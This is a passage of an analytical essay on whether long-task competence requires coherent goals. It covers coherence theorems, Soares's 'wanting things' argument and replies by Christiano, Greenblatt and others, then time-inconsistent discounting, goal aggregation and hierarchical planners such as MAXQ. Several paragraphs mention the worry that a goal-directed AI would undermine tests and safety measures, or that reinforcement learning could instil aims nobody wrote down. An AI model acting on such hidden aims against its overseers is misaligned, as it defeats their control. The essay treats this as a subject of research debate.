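In this setting, an agent that always stays put fails to reach better outcomes even though nobody offers it a bad trade. Wentworth and Lorell designed the example partly to show that a coherence argument doesn't need an exploiter. Critics of such arguments often point out that in real life no one will go around exploiting an inconsistent agent, and that the agent would notice if someone did.

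### Three ways to finish the project

Suppose the billing project can end with a system on the company's own server (A), a system on rented servers (B) or no working system (C). In May, the agent has just spent a week with either the company's technicians or an outside security consultant, and in both cases it can still reach all three outcomes. It builds A after a week with the technicians and B after a week with the consultant, and it never ends up with C.

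Building A after the week with the technicians is optimal only if V(A) ≥ V(B) and V(A) ≥ V(C). Building B after the week with the consultant is optimal only if V(B) ≥ V(A) and V(B) ≥ V(C). Together, these conditions require V(A) = V(B) ≥ V(C). Setting V(A) = V(B) = 1 and V(C) = 0 satisfies them, so the policy is optimal for a non-uniform set of values.

To an observer, this agent may seem to want different things in different contexts, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem implies only that if the agent is optimal for some fixed values, those values make A and B equally good. All three values would have to be equal only if the agent also made contradictory choices between C and the others, for example by sometimes ending up with no system when it could have built one.

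This is a much weaker requirement than Soares's. With 100 possible final states, a policy can choose inconsistently among 99 of them and still be optimal for some non-uniform values, as long as it avoids the remaining one whenever it can. Such an agent avoids one bad outcome, but its circumstances determine which of the others it reaches.

Treating the agent as indifferent can also hide a loss. If the company values A at 100 and B at 90, it loses 10 every time the agent builds B when it could have built A. An observer can't detect this loss from the agent's choices alone, because those choices are just as consistent with A and B being equally valuable.

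Since real agents are rarely exactly optimal, Wentworth and Lorell also sketch an approximate version. If a policy always achieves a value within ε of the best available, contradictory choices between A and B imply that their values differ by at most ε. The company's values of 100 and 90 are therefore consistent with an agent that is always within 10 points of the best. But the permitted differences add up when contradictions form a chain, so the approximate version constrains the values much less over long chains. If ten such contradictions link eleven outcomes, and the agent only ever chooses between neighbours in the chain, the best and worst outcomes can differ by 100 points.

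### Where the theorem stops applying

Wentworth and Lorell stress that the theorem applies only when the steps before the end have no value of their own, because large enough rewards along the way could make any policy optimal.

A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* illustrates this with a building that has two doors and two prize rooms. Room A is worth 5 points and room B is worth 4, so an agent that goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door contradicts itself. But suppose the agent also gets 3 points for walking straight ahead, which leads to A from the front door and to B from the side door. From the front door, A is then worth 8 and B is worth 4. From the side door, A is worth 5 and B is worth 7. The agent's choices are now optimal, because entering A from the front is a different outcome from entering A from the side.

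Many sensible agents care about how they reach an outcome. A contractor may refuse to copy customer records to an unsafe machine, even if nobody would find out and the finished system would be the same. The reply to the reader allows for occasional rewards along the way, provided there is plenty of "empty space" between them. A rule that applies to every action leaves no empty space, unlike a contract that pays at the end of each month.

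The proof also fails when the agent can't see the current state completely. Suppose moving the customer records automatically leads to a result worth 100 if the old database is sound and 20 if it is corrupt, while moving them by hand leads to a result worth 70 either way. An agent that puts the chance of corruption at 10% expects 92 from the automatic method and chooses it. If a faulty test raises a false alarm, the agent may put the chance at 50%. It then expects only 60 from the automatic method and moves the records by hand.

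If the database is in fact sound in both cases, the agent could have reached either the 100 or the 70 each time. Under the theorem, its contradictory choices would then imply that the two results are equally good, even though the agent's one fixed objective values them very differently. Wentworth and Lorell consider this the most important way their theorem is a toy. They expect that a more realistic version would have to infer the agent's beliefs along with its values.

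Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out another condition in the comments on the theorem. Suppose the process always starts in the same state and branches like a tree, so that no two paths lead to the same final state. Then any path the agent takes is the best way to reach its final state, and an observer can explain it by giving that state a value of 1 and all other final states 0. This would happen in the billing project if the final state included a complete record of every action since January.

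Wentworth accepts this as technically correct, but adds that the theorem assumes an agent that can observe the whole state. No real agent can keep track of every air molecule its past actions have disturbed. Byrnes regards the exception as mostly irrelevant in practice, because many different paths lead to the same result as far as anyone can measure. Someone who cares only about the contents of a ledger on 1 January 2050 can do anything for 25 years and then alter the ledger. If the ledger were impossible to alter, Byrnes would describe this person as caring about the whole course of events rather than about the distant future.

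The billing project avoids this problem if its final state includes only the finished system, the delivery date and the hours left over, because many histories then lead to the same final state.

Even then, the theorem can miss a change of direction during a project. Suppose an agent spends March preparing to use the company's own server and always switches to rented servers in May. Its policy in March already leads to rented servers, so it never reveals a preference for anything else. The wasted work shows up only because the final state includes the hours left over, just as in the example where the agent collected figures for a draft it never wrote.

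Another commenter doubts that the theorem supports any worry about capable AI, since it assumes that an agent has values over outcomes without showing why it should. Wentworth replies that most systems fit some utility function, but usually one that concerns only their immediate surroundings. He argues that to make and carry out long-term plans, a system must behave at least approximately as if it were maximizing a utility function over things far away. The commenter answers that an agent can have sensible preferences about distant outcomes, and make long-term plans, without being a thoroughgoing maximizer of anything.

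The commenter seems right about what the theorem establishes. The proof assumes that a policy is optimal for some final values and works out which choices are compatible with that. It doesn't show that an agent able to finish a billing system must be optimal or nearly optimal. The link between success on long tasks and steady steering comes from Soares's argument, which requires only enough steadiness to finish.

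### Persistence without a target of its own

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the most important objection to Soares. A system may be very good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. Christiano suggests considering what happens when someone asks the system the same question about Y. It might still pursue X, or it might just be good at working out which actions lead to which results.

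Suppose a short program prompts a language model every morning for a plan to get from the project's current state to the system described in the contract, then carries out the first step. When the database crashes, the program sends the same question with the new state, and the model suggests restoring a backup. If someone replaces the contract with one for a payroll system, the next morning's plan is for payroll. The program and the model together return to their target after every setback, but that target comes from the contract, and the model would work just as persistently towards any other.

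The toy theorem is compatible with this arrangement. When the contract is fixed, the program and the model always head for the contracted system, which is consistent with a value of 1 for that system and 0 for everything else. When the contract varies, the model heads for A if asked for A and for B if asked for B, although it could reach either. If the final state doesn't include the contract, this policy is consistent only with values that make A and B equally good, as one would expect of a model with no target of its own.

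Soares's earlier remark about biological experiments also contains an answer to this kind of objection. He argues that even in chess, an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, couldn't provide a complete plan before the game starts. It would have to either recommend running another reasoner during the game or receive each new position and suggest one move at a time. In the second case, he thinks calling the system an oracle is false comfort, because people would be following suggestions they couldn't understand.

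A commenter in the discussion asks why one can't just repeat the question whenever something changes, since asking many times doesn't seem very different from asking once. This is a good reply about where the target comes from. Soares is right that the system has to keep thinking as the project goes on, but the person or program asking the questions can keep supplying the target. His point about inscrutable suggestions is still a reason for caution. If nobody can follow the model's reasons for suggesting a step, a model with its own target could choose steps that serve that target.

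One way to look for such a target would be to ask a model for many different things. If it recommends renting an extra server in its plans for a billing system, a payroll system and a poem, getting the server might be a goal of its own. The first two plans would be weak evidence, because extra computing power helps with many jobs. The poem would be stronger evidence because the server is useless for it, just as the key was useless in the maze experiment when the language model fetched it after the researchers had removed the door.

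Christiano also questions Soares's example of foreshadowing. A writer, human or artificial, can decide how a series will end, make a note of it, and hint at it in the earlier books. To keep the same ending through years of writing, the writer only needs to consult the note.

Christiano thinks the argument uses two meanings of "want". If an AI helps to complete a long task, by Soares's definition the whole system wanted to complete it. Those who warn about AI then add that a system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures. But this is a reason for concern only if people can't control what the system wants, and in the case of the contract they can, by changing its text.

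Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, defended Soares in the same discussion. He thinks language models want things when people give them suitable prompts and put them in a program that lets them act. He considers the visibility and controllability of those wants a separate question, which Soares's title doesn't cover. Kokotajlo agrees that without such prompts and programs, language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time.

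Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that the separate question is the important one for many arguments about risk. He compares a language-model agent to an employee who thinks only about the present job while a manager with long-term aims keeps redirecting the work. People write the prompts and the program that do the redirecting, so they know where the long-term aim comes from. Greenblatt says this would no longer be true if most of an agent's ability came from extensive reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, because the training could instil aims that nobody had written down. Kokotajlo agrees that such training would make the agent's aims harder to see and control.

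Another comment describes a possible way to train an agent for a six-month task without rewarding it for the final result. A person reviews each hour of work and rates how well it seems to serve the long-term objective. For the billing project, this would produce 1,000 ratings instead of one in June. The agent might then aim only for a good rating in the current hour, while the reviewer considers the June delivery. According to the comment, such an agent may perform worse, because the actions that impress a reviewer aren't always the ones that work best. The comment doesn't estimate how much worse.

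The comment adds that companies often achieve long-term goals in a similar way. Someone replied that employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses, so people at every level want something. That may be true, but a clerk who wants this week's report to please the boss doesn't need to care about the company's position in ten years. The company's persistence shows that someone or something keeps the long-term aim in place, perhaps the board or a written strategy.

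In a December 2024 review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Byrnes agrees with Soares that engineers who make AI better at pursuing long-term goals are also creating the behaviour that worries people. But he points out that an AI, like a person, could want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity and be helpful. If its desire for integrity is strong enough, the AI will act on that desire when the two conflict. Such a billing agent would work around a crashed database but stop when the company told it to, even though the crash and the instruction would both prevent delivery.

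### Who has to keep the target fixed

The argument supports well the claim that some standard must last throughout a long task. If nothing in the agent, the contract or the surrounding organization keeps the work directed at the same result, 40 setbacks will usually lead to a different one. The standard can still be fairly loose, since an agent that accepts either kind of server, and chooses between them according to circumstances, can deliver a working system every time.

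There is less support for the claim that the agent itself must hold the standard, because the program with the contract is a counterexample in principle. But in practice, no contract covers everything. Suppose the contract requires the agent to transfer "all customer records", and 1,000 of the company's 30,000 records are incomplete. In March, the agent decides that incomplete records count and copies them as they are. In May, it decides that they don't count and starts rebuilding them from paper files, which takes six minutes per record. That adds 100 hours of work, a tenth of the budget, even though nobody has changed the contract.

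To avoid such reversals, the agent could record its decision in March and follow it in May. But the more unfamiliar the problems and the less supervision it has, the more often it will have to decide what the contract means without a recorded answer. It then needs a consistent way of interpreting what people ask for. This puts part of the standard inside the agent, which is the argument's best support for the stronger claim. But a consistent way of reading contracts would work equally well for a payroll system, so having one isn't the same as wanting a billing system.

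The argument does not extend from one task to the next. An agent can return to the billing system after every setback until June, then do the same with the payroll system until December, without ever weighing one against the other. Gillen argues that an agent would merge such aims once it examined them, but that is a separate argument about reflection and needs its own defence.

Christiano suggests another way a cross-task objective might arise. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different contexts is especially likely to want reward itself, or something that consistently goes with it. Such a system would seek the same thing in every task. But he doesn't think this tendency has much to do with task length. The same reasoning would apply to a system that had learned from thousands of five-minute jobs.

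## Keeping to a plan as preferences change over time

An agent can also give up a plan when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the billing agent decides on Monday to do some tedious checking on Tuesday, because the results will be useful on Wednesday. On Tuesday the contract is the same, the database is sound and the checking is as tedious as expected, but the agent no longer thinks it is worth doing.

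In the argument from consistency over time, a long plan consists of a first step and a continuation, which the agent chooses later. If by then the agent ranks the possible continuations differently, it will drop the one it planned, and the first step may have been a waste. According to the argument, an agent that reliably carries out long plans must therefore rank the same continuations the same way from start to finish.

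### Strotz's problem

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it if everything turns out as expected. He concluded that people generally won't, because the weight they give to an event depends on how far in the future it is.

Suppose the checking takes 6 units of effort on Tuesday and brings 10 units of benefit on Wednesday, and the agent gives half weight to everything after the present day. On Monday both the effort and the benefit lie ahead, so the plan is worth −3 + 5 = +2. On Tuesday the effort is immediate, so the plan is worth −6 + 5 = −1 and the agent drops it. If the agent spent 1 unit of effort on Monday getting ready, that effort is wasted.

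An agent that discounts at a constant rate doesn't reverse its plan, however impatient it is. If it takes off 10% for each day of delay, the plan is worth −5.4 + 8.1 = 2.7 on Monday and −6 + 9 = 3 on Tuesday, so the agent goes through with it. If it takes off half for each day of delay, the plan is worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 on Monday and −6 + 5 = −1 on Tuesday, so it never makes the plan. With a constant rate, getting a day closer multiplies the value of every future plan by the same positive number, which can't turn a gain into a loss. Strotz proved that when discounting depends only on distance in time, a constant rate is the only kind that never makes an agent revise its plans.

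Consistent preferences over time are a condition for keeping plans, but they don't make an agent good at long ones. An agent that halves the value of everything for each day of delay is consistent, but in January it would give almost no weight to delivering a project in June, so it would never start.

### Consistency, invariance and stationarity

Strotz's agent follows the same rule every day, yet it changes its mind. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse here. Imagine asking an agent three questions:

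- Now: on 1 March, would you rather have $100 that day or $105 a week later?
- Plan: on 1 March, would you rather have $100 on 29 March or $105 on 5 April?
- Review: on 29 March, would you rather have $100 that day or $105 a week later?

*Stationarity* means that adding the same delay to both options doesn't change how the agent ranks them, so the answers to Now and Plan match. *Time invariance* means that the agent's ranking depends on how far ahead the options are, not on the day it ranks them, so Now and Review match. *Time consistency* means that the agent ranks the same dated options the same way whenever it considers them, so Plan and Review match.

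Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if Now has the same answer as Plan and the same answer as Review, then Plan and Review must have the same answer. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs. Strotz's agent takes the $100 in Now and Review but the $105 in Plan. It is invariant but not stationary, so it can't be consistent.

Halevy put questions like these to students at the University of British Columbia, using real payments and a range of later amounts. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 made consistent choices about the $100 payments, and 15 of those 56 students were not stationary. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 had looked stationary on the first date. So an agent's answers on a single day are a poor test of whether it will keep to its plans.

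Some of the inconsistent students may have run short of money. Among the 64 whose patience changed over the four weeks, 21 took every immediate payment on at least one of the two dates, as people without cash might. An unexpected need for money would be new information rather than a new objective.

### A different answer on a different date

An agent can be consistent without being invariant if its discounting depends on the calendar date. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September, which he might value more as the day approaches, or might value because it is his birthday. If the birthday is the only reason, he gives that glass the same weight in March as in September.

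Suppose the billing agent gives full weight to everything up to 30 June, when the company's financial year ends, and half weight to everything afterwards. On 9 June someone offers it a job that costs 6 the next day and brings 10 the day after that. The job is worth −6 + 10 = 4, so the agent accepts. On 29 June it gets an offer in the same words. The cost would fall on 30 June and the benefit on 1 July, so the job is worth −6 + 5 = −1 and the agent refuses.

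This agent is not invariant, because its answer to the same question has changed. But it never abandons a plan, because it would also have refused the second job on any earlier date if someone had described the job by its dates. Its objective ranks complete outcomes, dates included, and that ranking stays the same all year. Strotz's agent, by contrast, follows an unchanging rule that ranks the same outcomes differently every day. The argument from consistency requires a stable ranking, which an unchanging rule doesn't guarantee.

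Earlier events can have the same effect as the calendar. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Schwarz imagines someone who likes wine now and then but not two days running. She had none yesterday, so she wants a glass today. She knows she will drink wine in nine days, so she doesn't want any in ten. When the tenth day comes, she still won't want it, so her preference about that day hasn't changed. But she wants wine today and won't want it then, which breaks invariance. Schwarz concludes that Halevy's definitions implicitly assume that the value of a good doesn't depend on what comes before or after it, although Halevy says in a footnote that he imposes no such restriction. The objection seems fair for wine and for most projects, where the value of checking the records depends on whether anyone checked them yesterday.

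The discount factor can vary with the situation. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers agents that satisfy the usual axioms for choice under risk, are time consistent, and have preferences that don't depend on history. For these agents, the value of a plan is the reward from the first step plus a discount factor times the expected value of the rest. The factor can depend on the current state and action, and can exceed 1 for a while, provided the agent discounts in the long run. Because the same positive factor multiplies the value of every continuation from that step, it can't change their order or turn Tuesday's −1 into Monday's +2.

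### Goals with different time preferences

Several goals can each be consistent and still produce an inconsistent agent when someone adds them up. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with an agent that chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the agent halves the value of play for each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only 10% for each day of delay. Adding the two gives these totals:

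| Schedule | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

Playing today gains 0.5 and loses 0.3 of work. Seen from today, playing tomorrow as well would gain only 0.25 and lose 0.27. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. When tomorrow comes, playing again gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, so the agent puts off work for another day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four schedules.

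Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, no method of combining goals meets all of his conditions. He requires each goal, and the combination, to satisfy the axioms of expected utility and to be time consistent. Two plans that rank equally under every goal must also rank equally under the combination. The method must work whatever the goals' discount rates, and every goal must affect the combined ranking.

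Suppose two goals have weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and let V₁ and V₂ be the values of some continuation tomorrow under each goal. Today the continuation contributes w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. Tomorrow, with the same weights, it is worth w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. These two sums rank all possible continuations in the same order only if γ₁ and γ₂ are equal.

The agent can keep to its plan if its weights depend on history, with each goal's weight multiplied by that goal's own discount factor at every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. It has to remember only one number for each goal. Because the discount factors are constant in this example, the starting date would be enough, and it could be stored outside the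 agent.

If all the goals have the same discount rate, fixed weights cause no trouble. The goals in the billing project probably do, since nobody has a reason to discount invoice features faster than customer records. The theorem matters more for an agent that serves several people who differ in patience.

### Principals who disagree about the facts

Weights can also shift because of what the agent observes, as in the earlier case of two owners with opposite sales forecasts. Critch (2017) shows in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that every efficient policy for such principals must multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent has observed.

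Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and the first puts the chance of rain at 0.8 while the second puts it at 0.2. If it rains, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. If they make the same forecasts for the next day and it rains again, the ratio rises to 16 to 1. If the next day is dry instead, the ratio returns to 1 to 1.

The rule follows from how each principal judges a policy in advance. An efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the two principals' expected gains, and each principal's expectation is based on their own probabilities for the possible observations. In the part of the sum that covers rain, the gains of the principal who gave rain a probability of 0.8 are therefore weighted by 0.8 times that principal's starting weight, and the other's gains by 0.2 times theirs.

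In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice, who is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensor, and Bob, who is 90% sure it will look green. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27. Critch shows that a robot that looks first and then applies fixed weights to their utilities always leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

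### Is the starting rule the common standard?

These agents keep changing the weights they give to different goals or people, but they do so by a rule fixed at the start. That rule is arguably the common standard. In his proof, Critch treats the efficient policy as the best response to a single imagined problem, in which a weighted coin toss that the agent never sees decides at the outset whose beliefs and wishes are correct. The starting odds of the toss are fixed, and updating them after seeing rain produces the change in weights from 1:1 to 4:1.

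Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, find something similar for groups whose members discount at different constant rates. If the group considers only its members' future welfare, it must shift weight towards the more patient members every year to stay consistent. If it considers their welfare over their whole lives, discounted from a fixed starting date, the weights stay constant. Both methods rank future plans identically, so whether the weights change depends partly on how the group measures welfare.

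The robot prefers to give the cake to Alice after seeing red and to Bob after seeing green, so a single ranking fits its choices only if outcomes include the colour. Adding such details could make any behaviour fit a single ranking, but here the rule specifies in advance how much the colour matters. If the weights went to 2 to 1 after rain instead of 4 to 1, anyone who knew the forecasts could see that the agent had broken the rule. So the rule seems to count as a fixed standard for the task, although the principals could keep it in a contract.

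Writing the rule down doesn't make people happy with it later. When the sensor shows red, Bob gets nothing, and he would gladly reopen the agreement to get half the cake. He wants the same things as before, but he lost his bet. Pitis points out a more general version of this problem. If an agent is perfectly time consistent, its preferences on the first day decide everything that follows, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. That is usually what the client wants from a six-month contract, but it is harder to defend for a plan meant to bind later generations.

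Pitis suggests a compromise, historical discounting, in which the influence of earlier preferences fades gradually. In a variant of the work-or-play example, the agent's preference shifts over ten days from constant play to playing once every ten days. Judged by its first-day preferences, the best schedule is still one day of play and then work forever, which is worth 3.20. An agent that gives past preferences no influence gets 2.635 by the same measure. An agent that retains 90% of their influence at each step plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105, or 97% of the maximum.

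A plan can deliver nearly all its value even if the preferences behind it don't last. But this depends on rewards arriving steadily and on discounting, which makes distant rewards count for little. If a project's only reward comes on delivery in June, an agent that keeps to the plan only until May gets none of it.

### Foreseeing later choices and binding oneself

An agent whose ranking does change can still complete some long plans. It can predict its own later choices and consider only the plans it will carry out, which Strotz calls consistent planning. On Monday the agent foresees that it will refuse the checking on Tuesday, so it skips the preparation, which would be a loss of 1 with no benefit. Suppose a lighter check brings a loss of 2 on Tuesday and a gain of 5 on Wednesday. It is worth −1 + 2.5 = +1.5 on Monday and −2 + 2.5 = +0.5 on Tuesday, so the agent chooses it and carries it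 out, although the full check would have been worth +2 by Monday's standard.

An agent whose ranking of plans changes from day to day can still keep to a plan if it always chooses the best one that its later choices won't undo. To do this, it has to predict its later choices accurately and give up plans that it ranks higher but would later abandon.

The main objection is that foresight can leave the agent worse off on every day of the plan. Suppose the agent gives later days half the weight of the current day, and has a check to do on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Each check has a value of −6 on the day it is done and 10 on the next day. Counting only the current day and later ones, doing all three is worth 3 on Monday, 11 on Tuesday and 9 on Wednesday, while doing none is worth 0 on each day. But each check on its own is worth −6 + 5 = −1 on the day the agent has to do it. The agent foresees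 that it will refuse on Tuesday and Wednesday whatever happens before, so it sees no reason to do Monday's check either, and does none.

The agent can instead bind itself. On Monday it promises to pay a colleague 3 on Tuesday if it skips the single check. On Tuesday, checking is then worth −1 and skipping is worth −3, so it does the check. The promise changes the agent's options without changing how it ranks work and rest. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine for a similar reason, although he gave up some interest.

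Binding oneself is risky when the future is uncertain, and Strotz thinks this is why people don't do it more. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the check will turn out to be useless on Tuesday. An agent that has bound itself irrevocably must do the check anyway, which is worth −3 by Monday's standard. The commitment is then worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. The promise to the colleague is better, because the agent can skip a useless check and accept the penalty of 3, which counts as 1.5 by Monday's standard. That arrangement is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.95. An agent that could be trusted to skip only useless checks would need no penalty and would get 1.4.

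It is also unclear why what an agent wants on Monday should override what it wants on Tuesday. Strotz calls a person over time "an infinity of individuals" and doubts that anyone can say in general which of them should decide. In practice, the penalty also gives the agent a reason to do something that passes for checking but no reason to care about the result, since a careless check would avoid the penalty and save most of the effort.

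### Resolute choice and intentions

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a further strategy, resolute choice. A resolute agent keeps its plan fixed and carries it out because it adopted that plan, without any outside penalty. In the example with three checks, it does all three and gets 3, 11 and 9 by the standards of the three days, while the agent that only foresees its choices gets 0 by each.

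A resolute agent loses some flexibility. It should still drop a check that turns out to be useless, so it has to distinguish new information from a change in how it weighs the same facts. This can be difficult for the agent to do, because an agent that wants to avoid a tedious job can usually find something that looks like new information.

Strotz states the main objection, which is that following a plan just because it was once the best is not rational if another plan is best now. On Wednesday, the agent already has the 10 from Tuesday's check. By Wednesday's standard, its position is worth 10 if it rests and 9 if it does the last check. Its resolve on Monday and Tuesday has benefited it, but keeping to the plan on Wednesday leaves it worse off by 1.

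McClennen replies that we should judge a way of choosing by how well the agent does over the whole plan. He adds that an agent which has sincerely adopted a plan prefers to carry it out, so it isn't acting against its present preferences. The first point is somewhat persuasive when there are three checks, because the complete plan is better than doing nothing by every day's standard. It is less persuasive when there is only one check, because Tuesday's agent gains nothing from Monday's resolve and loses 1. The second point comes close to conceding the argument from consistency. If adopting a plan makes the agent prefer it on both Monday and Tuesday, the agent has a stable ranking for the length of the plan, even though it created that ranking by making the plan.

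Resolve looks more reasonable when present preferences are a poor guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of a man attached to a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so he always prefers to move up once more. The highest settings are excruciating, and he would rather be at 0 with no money. His preferences don't change over time, but they are circular. He could choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, though one more step will still look better when he gets there. In his case, following the present preference is at least as open to the charge of irrationality as keeping to the plan.

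Michael Bratman, another philosopher, gives intentions a similar role but bases it on the limits of time and attention. On his account, someone who intends to do something stops considering incompatible options and works out the details using the options that remain. For example, an agent that intends to use the company's own server doesn't compare rented servers every morning. It can narrow its options this way without a complete ranking of outcomes.

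Suppose that reopening the plan takes 2 hours, and that on six occasions during the billing project it would reveal a change that saves 20 hours. Reopening the plan in all 120 sessions would take 240 hours and save 120. If there are 40 setbacks and each of the six occasions follows a setback, reopening the plan only after setbacks would take 80 hours and save the same 120. The agent therefore needs a good policy on when to reconsider, because with a poor one it will miss better plans or waste time looking for them.

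Intentions can also help when an agent can't rank its options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells John Broome's example of Abraham, who ranks neither obeying God nor saving his son Isaac above the other. He could set out for the mountain and then turn back at its foot, and each choice would be reasonable. But turning back there is worse than never setting out, because by then he has damaged Isaac's trust. If he formed an intention at the start, either to obey or to save Isaac, and kept to it, he would avoid that result without having to decide which value is greater.

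The usual objection to giving intentions this much authority is that intending a bad plan doesn't make it good. If the agent has reconsidered and found that rented servers would be better even after the cost of switching, its earlier intention seems to be no reason to continue. Bratman's point about limited time explains why the agent shouldn't reconsider too often, but it is less helpful once the agent has done so. Strotz's charge therefore still applies to an agent that has reconsidered without new information and no longer prefers its plan.

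An intention also settles only the matter it is about. Once the agent has delivered the billing system, the intention to deliver it no longer rules out any options.

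## Planners that give each subtask its own goal

Another way to get through a long task is to split it into subtasks and give each its own goal. The agent then makes most of its decisions without comparing complete outcomes. Many planning programs work like this, and experiments with them show roughly how much an agent loses when most of its decisions ignore the overall objective.

### A taxi and its task graph

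*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) presents MAXQ, a reinforcement learning method and one of the best-understood planners of this kind. Its standard test is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. The taxi must pick up a passenger at one of four marked squares and take them to one of the four. It loses 1 point for every move, pickup or putdown. It earns 20 points for delivering the passenger and loses 10 for trying to pick up or put down in the wrong place.

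A programmer first draws a task graph, which shows the subtasks each subtask can call. Root, at the top, represents the whole job and can call Get (fetch the passenger) and Put (deliver the passenger). Get and Put both call Navigate, which drives to a given square. A subtask runs until it finishes and then returns control to the subtask that called it, like a subroutine in a program.

Each subtask has a stopping condition, a list of permitted actions and a local reward, which Dietterich calls a pseudo-reward. The local reward specifies how desirable each possible way of finishing is. In his experiments, he usually gave good endings 0 and bad endings a fixed penalty such as −100. A subtask's objective also includes the ordinary penalties for its actions, so Navigate looks for the route to its target with the smallest total penalty, but it receives no reward for the delivery.

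Estimates of value then pass up the graph. The value of calling a subtask is the reward expected while it runs, plus the reward expected from finishing the parent's job afterwards:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a),

where i is the parent, s the current state and a the subtask it calls. Suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger, who wants to go to a place seven squares further on. Navigate has a value of −1. Get adds the cost of the pickup, which makes −2. After that, seven moves and a putdown cost 8 and the delivery earns 20, so finishing the job is worth +12. The value at Root is therefore −2 + 12 = 10.

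Only the real rewards and penalties go up the graph. MAXQ keeps a second set of estimates that includes the local rewards, and uses it only to choose actions inside the subtask. A local penalty of −100 for a bad ending can therefore change which actions are chosen in Navigate without being counted in Root's estimates. Passing the real penalties up the graph matters in practice. In an older method called Feudal-Q, each level chose among its subtasks without estimates of the penalties they would incur, and Dietterich reports that MAXQ did better on the task designed for it.

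### The room with two exits

A plan in MAXQ contains a separate policy for every subtask, and there are two ways in which such a plan can be the best. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best by that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of all the plans that the hierarchy allows. (A plan outside the hierarchy might be better still. For example, the hierarchy forbids the taxi to put the passenger down in the middle of Navigate.)

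The two can come apart in a very simple case. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and then go to a destination outside it. The room has two exits:

| Exit | Steps to reach it | Steps from there to the destination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If the first subtask is "leave the room" and both exits count equally as success, the robot takes exit A because it is closer. It then takes the shortest path from A to the destination. The robot completes each subtask in the fewest possible steps, so the plan is recursively optimal, but the whole trip takes 13 steps instead of 9.

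The programmer can fix this by giving each exit a penalty equal to the total penalty for the rest of the route. With a local reward of −10 at exit A and −4 at exit B, leaving by A scores −3 − 10 = −13 and leaving by B scores −5 − 4 = −9. The robot now chooses B, although "leave the room" still refers only to the room and its two exits. In Dietterich's version of the example, using the exits' values of −2 and −6 as local rewards makes the whole route optimal.

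A rough penalty can give the right answer from some starting squares but not others. From the square above, the penalty at A must exceed the penalty at B by more than 2. From a square one step from A and five from B, the totals are 11 and 9, and the difference must be more than 4. The true remaining costs, which differ by 6, work as penalties from every square in the room.

But the penalties work only for that destination. Suppose the next destination is 4 steps from A and 10 from B. From the original square, the best route goes through A and takes 7 steps. If nobody changes the penalties, the robot leaves by B and takes 15. Over one trip to each destination, it averages 12 steps with the old penalties, 10 with no penalties and 8 with the right penalties for each destination. A local goal that includes outdated information about the larger task can therefore be worse than one that includes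 none.

Most of the difficulty is in finding the right penalties, because they are the values of the rest of the task. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves all the subtasks, uses the solution to correct the guesses, and repeats. It converges on a hierarchically optimal plan, but solving the subtasks repeatedly isn't always faster than solving the undivided problem once.

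A programmer can also give the subtask the robot's destination as an input. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, note that MAXQ lets the programmer add relevant facts as inputs to one subtask without changing the others. They warn that these facts may be hard to identify because they vary by application.

Careless local goals can keep a robot from ever reaching its destination, which is worse than a detour. Dietterich considers a case where the robot can also walk back into the first room, and the programmer counts the second subtask as a success if the robot reaches the destination or leaves the second room. From most squares, the quickest way to succeed is to go back through the door it just used. The first subtask then sends it out again, and the robot walks back and forth forever while succeeding at every subtask. Counting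 only the destination as a success solves the problem, but Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make and expected them to be hard to avoid in more complicated tasks.

### Why Dietterich accepts the loss

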